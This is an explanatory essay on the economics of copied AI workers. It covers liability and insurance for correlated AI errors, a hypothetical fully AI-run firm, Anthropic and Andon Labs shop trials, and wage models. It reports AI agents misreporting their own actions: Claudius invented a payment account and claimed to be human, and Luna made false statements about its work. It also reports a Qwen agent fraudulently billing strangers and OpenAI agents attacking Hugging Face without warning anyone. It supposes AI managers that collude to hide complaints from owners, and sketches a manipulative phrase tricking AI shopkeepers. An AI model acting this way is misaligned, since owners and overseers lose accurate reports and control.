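Suppose a heating company in the EU uses an AI worker to advise its customers. During a cold week, 10,000 customers ask what to do with their boilers while they are away. The right answer is to leave the frost protection on. Each customer talks to a different copy of the AI worker, and every copy says to switch the boiler off completely. Pipes burst in every house, causing €3,000 of damage per house and €30 million in total.

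The heating company would probably have to pay first, because a court that followed the reasoning in *Moffatt* would treat the advice as the company's own. The company could then try to recover the money from the AI's developer, but software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at about one year's fees. If those were €500,000, the heating company would have to cover the remaining €29.5 million itself. If it went bankrupt, the householders would have to seek compensation from its insurer or the developer.

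The householders could sue the developer under the directive, since they are individuals and their homes are private property. The developer might reply that a wrong sentence is only information. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled under the older directive that a column telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes mere information. A householder can argue that an AI worker is software, and that software is defective if it gives dangerous advice, but courts haven't settled the point. Her case would be easier if the AI had switched off the boiler itself.

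Copying makes it easier to prove that something went wrong. If a human adviser makes a mistake on the phone, it may be the customer's word against hers. If copies of an AI adviser give 10,000 people the same wrong advice, those people have a record of it and can share the cost of lawyers and experts.

It is harder to prove whose fault it was. The bad advice might have come from a line in the heating company's skill file or from something the model learned in training. The company has the file, the developer has the weights, and the householders have neither. An expert could ask the same question with and without the skill file and see whether the error appears in both cases. This works only if somebody has kept the same version of the model and will let the expert use it. METR couldn't question the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted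 it.

Insurers can cover 10,000 human advisers cheaply because the advisers don't all make the same mistake in the same year. Copies of an AI adviser are harder to insure. Even if each copy has the same 1% chance as a human of making a €3,000 mistake, if one makes it, they all do.

| | 10,000 human advisers | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Most years | About 100 claims | No claims |
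| One year in 100 | About €370,000 or more | €30 million |

A premium of €30 per adviser covers the average loss in both cases. The insurer needs only a modest extra reserve for human advisers, but for the copies it must have €30 million available at any time. Insuring 50 other companies that use the same model wouldn't reduce the risk, because the same flaw could affect them all. In 2025 Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could afford a $400 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

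Real copies' mistakes are less closely linked than this, especially across companies with different instructions, so an insurer would expect something between the two columns. The insurer could also require the heating company to try each new version on 100 customers before giving it to the other 9,900. That would limit the damage from this mistake to €300,000, but only if the company waits long enough to hear about the burst pipes, which the first 100 customers may not find until they get home.

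## A company run entirely by AI copies

The heating company in the last example still has human managers, who can try a new AI adviser on 100 customers before trusting it with the rest. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical company in which AI copies do all the work, including the managing. Patel developed it in 2025 with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then researchers at Epoch AI. The essay is about future AI that can do almost anything a person can, not today's models.

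### Four steps to a firm without people

The argument starts with copying talent. A company with one outstanding engineer in AI form could run a million copies of her, each with her skills, judgement and tacit knowledge. It could also copy a whole team that works well together, such as the early staff of SpaceX, and set the copies to work on a thousand projects.

The next step is to copy the chief executive. Patel's example is Google's Sundar Pichai, who can't personally oversee 200,000 employees. Giving each of them five minutes would take him more than 16,000 hours, but about 100 AI copies of him, running day and night, could do it every week. Patel would replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers with such copies, so that one person's vision shaped every product and negotiation.

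A central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", then absorbs every copy's experience through written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal numbers, or changes to its weights. Summaries already work in a simple form. OpenAI's staff used one to pass findings between groups of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. The other methods face Hanson's objection to Shulman that there may be no easy way to combine a thousand specialists' lessons in one mind. The lessons can also conflict. A copy in Osaka may learn that customers like long, formal replies, while a copy in Texas learns that they like two-line replies. Averaging these lessons would suit neither group, so the central AI has to remember where each one applies.

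Patel suggests that it could make sense for Google to spend $100 billion a year on compute for this central AI, because a single strategic insight could be worth billions. For example, the AI could simulate how a regulator would react to a takeover and compare a thousand strategies. But no quick test can show which simulation is right, so a mistake they all share could go unnoticed.

In the last of the four steps, successful firms reproduce. Patel is 25% confident in the whole argument. If the steps were independent and equally likely to be right, that would put each at 71%, so someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

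### Why companies don't have offspring

The essayist Gwern Branwen compares markets with biological evolution in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. In a passage that Patel quotes, he asks why the best companies don't clone themselves and take over every industry. He answers that corporations "are made of people, not interchangeable, easily copied widgets". A restaurant chain can give a new branch its recipes and manual, but the manager who made the first branch a success can't work full-time at both.

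An earlier essay, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, explains why competition isn't enough to make companies evolve. Offspring also have to resemble their parents, and much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, who can't be copied.

Suppose a town has 100 cafés, and the best ten earn 20% more than average. Each of the ten starts ten new cafés, which replace the original 100. Average earnings rise by 2% if each new café keeps only a tenth of its parent's advantage, and by 20% if copied AI staff carry over all of it.

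That works only if the staff caused the advantage. If half of it came from luck, such as a site beside a railway station, even perfect copies would earn only 10% more. Perfect copying also prevents further selection, because the owner can't pick the best of ten identical cafés. A firm that wanted to keep improving would have to vary its copies on purpose and accept that many of the variations would fail.

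### What would stop it growing

If a company can copy any expert it needs, it may seem to have no reason to buy anything from another company. Patel turns to the economist Ronald Coase, who explained in 1937 why companies exist. Buying work on the open market has its own costs, such as finding a supplier, agreeing a price and enforcing the deal. A company avoids these by employing people and telling them what to do, but managing them also costs money, and costs more as the company grows. It stops expanding when doing one more job in-house would cost as much as buying it.

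For example, a furniture maker that needs a contract drafted could have its own lawyer do it for $470, plus $100 for management. It could also hire an outside firm for $480, plus $50 for finding the firm and negotiating with it.

| | Cost in-house | Cost from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $570 | $530 |
| AI cuts the management cost to $20 | $490 | $530 |
| AI also cuts the cost of finding and haggling to $5 | $490 | $485 |

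Patel stresses the change in the second row. He expects companies to become much larger because copies could share information with almost no misunderstanding. But an AI agent could also get quotes from 50 law firms in a minute, so the furniture maker would go back to buying its contracts. It is unclear which cost AI will cut more. Imas and colleagues have since built a formal model of when copying would produce giant firms.

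Patel doesn't think one company must end up running the whole economy. Following Branwen, he argues that planning inside a firm can be quick and efficient but needs an outside check, which profit and loss provide. A thousand AI managers may agree that a new sofa is wonderful, but the company finds out whether they are right only when it tries to sell the sofa. A firm that had absorbed all its suppliers and rivals would have few outside prices or competing products to learn from.

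He also expects competition to move from talent to data. General Motors could copy an engineer as good as any at Tesla, but it still wouldn't have Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving data used to train it.

### One aim, possibly the wrong one

Patel's claim that such a firm would have no principal-agent problem among its staff is partly right, because copying removes some of the problem's usual causes. A human sales manager may overstate next year's sales to protect her budget and her chances of promotion. An AI copy has no career and little reason to care whether it or another copy gets the credit.

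But Patel also suggests the firm might give more money and computing power to departments that perform well. If it trained or selected copies under that rule, it could favour those that overstated their results, and the sales manager's old motive would return. He expects the firm to train specialised copies for different jobs, so their weights would differ and their aims might too.

Even copies that share the same aim may not have the one their owners wanted. Suppose a company trains its AI managers to keep complaints low, and they learn to hide the complaints form. The managers would then cooperate to hide it in every branch. If each of 50 human managers had an independent 2% chance of telling the board, the board would have a 64% chance of hearing about it. With 50 copies that all make the same decision, the chance stays at 2%. Real copies vary more than that, but METR found none that warned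 a human among the hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Patel concedes that the problem between managers and shareholders would get worse. The AI managers would know everything about the company, while the shareholders would still know "roughly nothing". Disagreements among staff give shareholders some protection today, because an ambitious deputy may expose a failing boss or an unhappy engineer may talk to a journalist. An auditor who interviewed 50 copies of one AI manager could hear the same false account from all of them. The owners could hire an AI from another developer to inspect the books, but that AI would depend on records the managers keep.

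### A shopkeeper called Claudius

Nobody has tested Patel's company at near full size. The closest evidence comes from small businesses run by one or a few agents. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, put a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent's instructions, which Willison quotes in part in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

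The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web, keep notes and chat with customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs filled the fridge and posed as Claudius's wholesaler.

The shop lost money. Anthropic traces the steepest loss to a craze for tungsten cubes, which Claudius bought in bulk and sold for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

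Most of Claudius's errors came from giving in to people. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When one of them questioned this, it agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also spent a night and a morning insisting that it was a human who would make deliveries in a blue blazer, and Anthropic couldn't fully explain why.

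These errors bear on Patel's claim. Claudius had one boss and one stated goal, and no salary or colleagues to distract it, but its training as a helpful assistant still inclined it to please the customer instead of the owner. This is a principal-agent problem that any copy of Claudius would also have had.

### A manager with the same weakness

For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It gave Claudius software for tracking customers, a record of what each item had cost and a better way to search for suppliers. Claudius also had to follow procedures, such as looking up the cost and delivery time before quoting a price for a new product. This made its prices higher and its promises more realistic.

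Anthropic also added two agents. Clothius designed T-shirts and other branded goods, and Seymour Cash was a chief executive meant to stop Claudius from giving things away.

After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which also cost the shop money. It rejected more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, which Anthropic blames on their shared model. Clothius was more useful, partly because it had a clearly separate job.

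This is a small-scale version of Patel's plan to replace middle managers with copies, and the copy supervised poorly. Procedures worked better, because a rule to check the cost before quoting a price doesn't depend on the judgement of the model making the mistake.

The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. It's hard to say which change caused the improvement, because Anthropic introduced the models, tools and procedures over the same months, while customers were getting tired of haggling. The agents still needed people to correct them. Cash and Claudius were about to agree a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage.

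The system did worse with outsiders. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists test it, and they talked it into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

### Bigger shops and newer models

Models have since become much better at running a vending machine. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year of running one. Each model starts with $500 and deals with suppliers that may try to cheat it. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500. In June 2026, Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, said he didn't think humans could run the real machines much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

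Shops with premises and staff have done worse. Andon Labs opened two in April 2026, including a café in Stockholm run by an agent built on Google's Gemini. The agent arranged the electricity and the outdoor seating permit competently, but *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month it had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 and taken only $5,700 in sales. Some of the money went on setting up, and some on 3,000 rubber gloves and on tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs suspects that the agent forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted in the text it could process at one time.

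The other is Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by Luna, an agent based on Claude. Luna started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left by September, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Sales were well below the cost of running the AI. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he was almost running the store himself, alongside an AI that "has a checklist".

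Luna also recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, which has an AI-written summary, lists false statements by Luna about what it had done in the store, which would have misled an owner who knew the business only through Luna's reports.

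The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had no premises or human staff. Three of the strongest models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business. The models could use a bank account, a browser, email and extra agents, but got no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
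|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

The model that sold nothing won because the ranking was by profit. It had predicted that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributes more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). The trial lasted only 77 hours, and plenty of human founders would also have lost money three days after launching a website. Still, the results differ greatly from those in the simulation, where customers walk past the machine every day, whereas a new online business has to find its own.

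Andon Labs had banned unsolicited messages. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial without that rule, in which seven agents each got $300 and a computer and were told only to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. One, running on the Chinese model Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and the testers immediately cancelled the invoices. Another collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them bulk emails.

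Owners want as much profit as possible without fraud, spam or a ruined reputation, but that balance is hard to write down. Claudius gave too little weight to profit, while the Qwen agent pursued almost nothing else. A company of copies would need to get the balance right in the original AI.

### From one fridge to a thousand branches

These trials test whether an agent can stay on course for months, resist tricks and remember what it has ordered. They provide almost no evidence about merging the knowledge of thousands of copies or making decisions such as whether to build a factory. They also involve few agents, and even these can struggle with many requests at once. When about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to one of Andon's agents, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson told Lichtenberg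 that the agent does very well with one task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. A large company could give each request its own copy, but then the copies would have to avoid buying the same thing twice.

A weakness in one shop would matter more in a chain. Suppose a customer finds a sentence that persuades an AI shopkeeper to hand over a $500 games console. If 1,000 branches use the same model and instructions, she can post the sentence online, and the chain could lose a console at every branch by the evening, costing it $500,000. A thousand human shopkeepers wouldn't all fall for it. But the chain can correct the instructions once and protect every branch.

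A large company could also spread the cost of writing good procedures over all its branches, which a single gift shop can't do. Andon Market's losses therefore don't prove that an AI-run chain would fail. High rent and wages also account for part of those losses, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026). Petersson guesses that AI could replace the staff of a company like Walmart in about two years and of a health care business in about five. But he also says that, in his experience, the agents do best in the simplest businesses, which is a reason for caution.

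### Who owns a firm without employees

Andon Market's website has called the shop "AI-owned" and printed a motto signed "Luna, Owner", but Luna legally owns nothing. Andon Labs' founders told ABC News in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that they signed the lease and gave Luna its instructions. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay.

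An AI model isn't a legal person, so it can't hold property or employ anyone in its own name. A company can do both, and it can exist without staff. Shareholders own it and a board directs it. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be human.

Requiring a human director may have little effect if the director signs whatever the AI recommends. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of automated companies, describes a world where most countries still require human boards but board members leave much or all of their work to AI. A court could still question the director who signed, but that person might not be able to explain the decision.

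Some owners would welcome a company without workers. Daniel Miessler, a security specialist, argues that the ideal number of human employees in any company is zero. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero'* that Alex Imas, one of the economists behind *Organizing Intelligence*, called this "trivially true" for a business but warned that if nobody worked, nobody would have money to buy anything. Shareholders, like Hanson's wealthy retirees, could still buy things, but people with only their wages couldn't.

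No large company runs without human staff today. There are small attempts, and several firms sell tools for creating more. Andon Labs opened its platform for AI-run businesses to a waiting list in September 2026, and Y Combinator's *NanoCorp* page advertises companies that an agent runs with "no human intervention". To test its system on an established business, the startup Skyfall AI plans to buy a small software or online retail company for up to $1 million, let its AI take over pricing, marketing, finance and customer support, and gradually reduce the human role (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). Skyfall would own the company, so Skyfall's founders would still decide what the AI was for and whether to switch it off.

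## A model of wages and firm size when expertise can be copied

Patel's essay describes a company of AI copies but doesn't work out how it would affect the pay of people who compete with it. *Organizing Intelligence*, by two economists and an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, addresses that question with a mathematical model in which people and copies sort themselves into competing firms. Imas and colleagues stress that the results are scenarios that follow from the model's assumptions. These scenarios are not forecasts and don't represent Google's plans.

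### Fourteen people and two skills

The paper begins with a tiny economy of 14 people, who make a product that needs both coding and writing.

| Role | Number | Coding skill | Writing skill | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

Firms can also run as many AI copies as they like, at a compute cost of 1 each. Wages are in the same unit, so someone who earns 4 costs as much as four copies. Anyone who stays out of these firms gets 0.25 instead.

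The model separates competence, which is how well a worker or team does the tasks, from coordination, which is how well workers keep producing as their group grows. It measures competence with the harmonic mean of the two skills:

competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder working alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, although the ordinary average of 9 and 1 is 5. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number because a strong skill can't make up for a very weak one. For example, an excellent program is hard to sell if nobody can follow the manual. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5, almost three times that of any member working alone, even though no one has learned anything new.

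In a firm of m workers, each produces:

competence × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(coordination − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last term is the cost of keeping in step with more colleagues. It reduces output more and more as the firm grows, provided that coordination is below 1. Output per worker is highest when the firm has this many workers:

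best size = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

With coordination of 0.75, the best firm size is six. In a balanced firm of six, each person produces 5 × 4.48 × 0.615 = 13.8 units. Two such firms produce 165 units, while a single firm of 12 would produce 159. This is the model's version of Coase's limit on the size of a company.

With coordination of 0.97, the best firm size is about 57. Each member of a firm of 57 coordinators would produce 4.9 units, about as much as each member of a firm of six coders, even though the coordinators are far less competent. But this economy has only two coordinators, so they add more to output in teams with the specialists.

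Before AI arrives, the product sells for 0.30 a unit and competition leaves firms with no profit. A specialist in a balanced team therefore earns 13.8 × 0.30, or 4.13. Coders with no writers to work with would earn only 1.49. When one coordinator joins each team, total output rises to 182 units, specialists earn 4.15 and coordinators earn 2.41. A coordinator would score lowest on any test of individual skill and would earn 0.70 alone, but she raises her colleagues' output.

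### How a human team can beat a better AI

Suppose an AI model scores 4 in both skills. Its competence is then 4, more than double that of any of the 14 people. A firm of copies of this model also has a competence of 4, because every copy has the same strengths and weaknesses, so it is still less competent than the balanced human team, which has 5.

If the AI coordinates as well as the average person in this economy (0.78), each copy produces 11.7 units, compared with 13.8 for each member of the human team. A firm can therefore pay a specialist 17% more than a copy costs and still compete.

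This advantage depends on the model's assumption that there is only one kind of AI. If a developer sold an AI coder with the human coders' scores and an AI writer with the human writers' scores, copies could form the same balanced teams. The specialists' wage would then fall to 1, the cost of a copy, much as in Hanson's economy. Firms already retrain models for particular jobs and give agents different skill files, so human teams may be easier to match than the example suggests.

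### Four kinds of AI

The example economy has two markets. In the large one, buyers will take almost any quantity. In the niche one, the price drops as firms sell more and reaches zero at 200 units. Imas and colleagues work out what happens with four kinds of AI. They call AI "supercompetent" if it beats every person at both tasks, and "supercooperative" if its coordination is above 1.

| | No AI | Minimal AGI | Supercompetent AI | Supercooperative AI | Superintelligence |
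|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score in each skill | – | 1.69 | 12 | 1.69 | 12 |
| AI's coordination | – | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| Specialist's wage | 4.15 | 2.90 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Coordinator's wage | 2.41 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| People at work | 14 | 14 | 14 | About 13 | 12 |

Minimal AGI, which is no better than the average of the 14 people working alone, still cuts specialists' pay by 30%, from 4.15 to 2.90. Firms of copies can make the product for 0.20 a unit, so the price falls by a third and the specialists lose part of their scarcity rent. All 14 people keep working, so an economy could go through this stage without any rise in unemployment.

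The specialists' wage falls from 4.15 to 2.90, but the product also gets cheaper, so their wage now buys 14.4 units instead of 13.8. A specialist who spends most of her pay on things that AI makes cheaper is slightly better off, but one who spends most of it on rent is much worse off. The coordinators are worse off either way, because their wage now buys 6.4 units instead of 8.0.

Supercompetent AI reverses the ranking of the two groups. The specialists move to the niche market, where their teams can still compete, and the coordinators go to work with the copies. A coordinator earns a wage of 0.48, and only about a sixth of it pays for her own coding and writing. The rest pays for what she adds by helping very productive copies work together. The best size for a firm of copies is still seven, because greater competence raises output by the same proportion at every size.

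Better coordination makes firms larger. The best size is 34 at a coordination of 0.95, 174 at 0.99 and about 1,750 at 0.999. Above 1 there is no best size, because every extra copy makes the others more productive. At 1.60, a large firm that grows tenfold gets about four times as much from each copy. Smaller rivals can't match its costs, so a single firm takes almost all of the large market, even though its copies are no better at coding or writing than an average person. Human coordination is then worth much less, and about one of the two coordinators is out of work.

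With superintelligence, neither coordinator has a job. The specialists keep theirs because the niche market is too small for a giant firm to use its advantage. Their two teams still supply 165 of the market's 187 units, but if their pay fell by another 7%, they would be no better off working than not working. The example covers only AI that has just become superintelligent, and Imas and colleagues don't say what happens to these jobs if AI improves further.

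The paper lists forces that would probably prevent a single firm from growing without limit, such as regulation, competition between AI suppliers and capacity shortages. Demand also limits the firm's growth. Once the giant firm supplies everything its customers want, further improvements let it meet that demand with fewer copies, so it shrinks.

Ord's estimates of coordination for today's agents range from 0.48 to 0.68, well below 1. With these figures, the example's formula gives a best team size of two to four copies, yet OpenAI put about 10,000 on one proof. The formula can't predict the size of any real firm, because it ignores the value of finishing sooner and its figure of 1.75 is illustrative.

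### Losing jobs gradually or all at once

Imas and colleagues also follow the economy as AI improves. They raise the value of not working from 0.25 to 1, equal to the cost of a copy, which puts both coordinators out of work from the start. The effect on the specialists depends on whether they work alongside copies or in firms of their own.

In the first case, the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while both its skills improve, and a firm in the niche market employs both specialists and AI copies. The number of specialists it needs falls gradually, from 4.6 when the AI scores 3.00 in each skill to 2.4 at 3.15 and none at about 3.30. (The model allows fractions of a person, like part-time staff.)

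In the second case, AI's skills stay at 4 and its coordination improves. Shortly before the change, all 12 specialists work in human-only firms.

| AI's coordination | Output per copy | Output per person in a human team | Specialists at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 12 |
| 0.85 | 13.7 | 13.8 | 12 |
| 0.86 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 0 |

Between 0.85 and 0.86, each copy's output rises by only 2.5%, but AI firms become cheaper than human ones and all 12 specialists lose their jobs. The specialists' wage falls from 1.14 to 1 beforehand, which gives some warning that employment figures would not.

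Job losses tend to be gradual when people and AI copies are good at different things, because a firm gains by employing both. They tend to be sudden when one group is better at both the tasks and coordination, because mixing the two holds the better group back. An economy can move from the first pattern to the second as AI improves. A real economy has hundreds of occupations that would reach the point of sudden job losses at different times, so the losses could still look gradual in the national totals.

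Wages can also change direction. In another of the paper's examples, better AI at first makes firms larger, which raises the pay of people who coordinate well, but their pay falls as AI improves further. If firms had stayed the same size, it would have fallen from the start.

### Pay tied to the compute it saves

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo leaves firms out and looks at the very long run. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work with enough compute, and that compute keeps growing without limit. Some work, probably including energy production, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as live performance, is supplementary. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too.

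A person who does the same work as AI then earns what the compute she saves could have produced:

wage = output from one unit of compute × units of compute needed to replace the worker

If replacing a plumber takes 10 units of compute and each unit can produce $5,000 worth of goods a year, the plumber earns $50,000. People in supplementary jobs that AI hasn't taken over earn less than the compute needed to replace them could produce, because otherwise automating their jobs would be profitable.

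This wage doesn't rise with the economy. Suppose there are 100 such workers and each would take 10 units of compute to replace, so together they are worth 1,000 units. If the economy also has 1,000 units of actual compute, workers receive half of all income. If it has 99,000 units, each worker earns the same, but the labour share (the fraction of income paid to workers) is only 1%. The labour share therefore tends towards zero as compute grows.

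Restrepo also shows that total wages don't fall below their level before AI. If they did, a group of workers could form a separate economy without AI and earn what they used to. This protects workers only as a group, since some can lose while others gain. The result is also less certain if the separate economy would have to compete with AI companies for land and energy.

The transition to this outcome could be gradual or sudden. If compute is scarce, firms automate each job only once they can afford to, and wages change slowly. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better AI, a breakthrough can suddenly cut a group's pay. For example, surgeons might be paid very well while surgery is the last job AI can't do, then lose their scarcity rent as soon as it can.

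*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points out that tasks people find easy, such as walking through a cluttered room, can take far more computation than mathematics. If physical bottleneck work needs enough compute, people may go on doing it for a long time and keep a share of income. In the model from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, automation raises wages as long as labour is scarce compared with capital and then lowers them sharply, so a period of rising wages wouldn't rule out a later fall.

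### When AI gives advice and when it does the work

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, give more weight to how much each person knows. In their model, less knowledgeable people try problems first and pass the ones they can't solve to experts. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so nobody can tell who can solve a problem until someone tries.

In one of their examples, knowledge is spread evenly, from people who can solve no problems to people who can solve them all. Answering a request for help takes an expert half as long as a worker spends on a problem. Suppose AI can solve 85% of problems and compute is abundant. The model's equations then give these wages, where 1 is the value of a solved problem:

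| | No AI | AI that only gives advice | AI that can also work by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who can solve no problems | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Someone who can solve every problem | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

If AI can only give advice, there is more AI advice than anyone needs, so it is free. The novice uses it to solve 85% of her problems and keeps all the proceeds. The expert is worse off because her advice has to compete with free advice from AI.

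If AI can also work by itself, a copy that advises the novice could be earning money elsewhere, so she has to pay for its advice and keeps only half of what she produces. The expert gains because she can supervise about 13 copies that do the routine work and bring her only the problems they can't solve. Total output is also higher, so a government that restricted AI to giving advice would get less inequality but a smaller economy.

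A weak AI that works by itself is worse for the novice. If it can solve only 42.5% of problems, her wage falls to 0.27, because the best experts switch to supervising copies of the AI and she has to get help from less knowledgeable people. Anyone who knows exactly as much as the AI is always worse off.

The result for AI that gives advice fits the study of the software company's support staff, where novices gained most from the assistant. That study may be a poor guide to the effects of Klarna's chatbot, because the chatbot works by itself.

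Ide and Talamàs assume that there is always more work than people and copies together can do, which rules out unemployment. In a variation where copies outnumber the available jobs, everyone who knows less than the AI is out of work.

Ide and Talamàs's later model, in *The Turing Valley* (2024), shows that broader AI skills can sometimes raise pay. In the model, an AI tries each problem first and passes those it can't solve to a person. A lawyer might receive 40 problems and be able to solve 20. If the AI learns to solve 10 of the 20 that neither could solve, she receives 30 problems and solves two-thirds of them instead of half. Her time is worth more, although the AI does more of the work. If the AI instead learns to solve 10 of the problems she could solve, she solves only a third of the remaining 30, and her time is worth less.

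### Why the models favour different people

Different people gain in each model because different things are scarce. In Imas and colleagues' example, good coordination is scarce until AI gets better at it, so the two coordinators overtake the specialists for a while. In Ide and Talamàs' model, the hardest problems always need a person, which benefits the most knowledgeable people. If AI can solve every problem, those people lose too. In the long run of Restrepo's model, AI can do everything, so only compute is scarce and its owners receive nearly all the income.

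The models also use different units for wages, which makes their results seem to disagree more than they do. The fall from 4.15 to 2.90 is in units of compute cost. Restrepo measures what wages can buy, as do Ide and Talamàs, and in both models workers' total pay rises. By that measure, the combined wages of the 14 people also rise when minimal AGI arrives, from 182 units of the product to 185.

The models also cover different time horizons. A paralegal who wants to know about the next five years would learn little from a model in which compute has grown without limit. Whether AI will advise her or replace her matters more, and Ide and Talamàs address that question directly. None of the models can predict when any of this will happen.

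### Who would buy what the copies make

A common objection is that an economy can't run on copied AI workers, because people without wages couldn't buy what the copies produce. Imas made a similar point about companies with no employees.

The usual reply is that somebody receives the money from every sale. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion of goods a year and pays $60 billion in wages and $40 billion to owners. AI then doubles output and cuts wages to $10 billion. Owners receive the other $190 billion, so total income is still enough to buy everything the economy makes.

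But the owners won't buy the same things. They might spend their money on more data centres and larger houses, while supermarkets in ordinary towns lose customers. The economy could also fall into a slump if owners saved a lot of their income and nobody borrowed it to spend or invest. These models don't cover that danger, because they assume prices adjust until everything sells. So the objection is right that workers might not have the money to buy the output, but wrong that there couldn't be enough money overall.

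AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that workers could still do well if AI leaves some essential tasks to them. Machines replaced most American farm workers, but they also made food cheap, and people now spend their money on things that still need human labour. A pound of corn costs about 10 cents at the farm and $4 as corn chips, largely because people still drive the lorries and stock the shelves. The article therefore argues that it would be better for workers if AI were far better than people at the tasks it takes over, since a slight advantage would destroy jobs without lowering prices much. This argument fails if AI takes over the remaining essential tasks too. The article accepts that the owners of the machines would then receive almost all the income, and that how to share it would have to be a political decision.

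Restrepo mentions two ways of sharing the income from compute. A government could tax the owners of compute and pay everyone a universal income, or it could treat compute as a public resource, like land, and distribute the returns. In the example with 99,000 units of compute, a 1% tax on income from compute would raise almost as much as the total paid in wages. Owners could easily afford this tax, but they might resist it or move their computers abroad.

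Compensating people whose pay has fallen because of AI is harder early on, when AI hasn't yet made the economy much richer. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into those AI can replace, those who help to build it, and those in neither group, such as nurses. Wages fall in the first group, rise faster than the economy in the second, and keep pace with the economy in the third. A tax on the second group can compensate the first and still leave everyone better off than before AI.

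The right tax rate depends on the government's aim. If it only wants to keep the first group's standard of living where it was, the rate rises at first and later falls, because the people paying the tax become so much richer. If it wants all workers to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising. If one company has a monopoly on AI, it charges more, so AI spreads more slowly and displaces fewer people. The company's profits are too small at first to pay for the compensation, so the government would still have to tax some workers. Jackson and Kanik assume that taxing wages doesn't make anyone work less, which makes these policies look easier than they would be.

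### Jobs and pay so far

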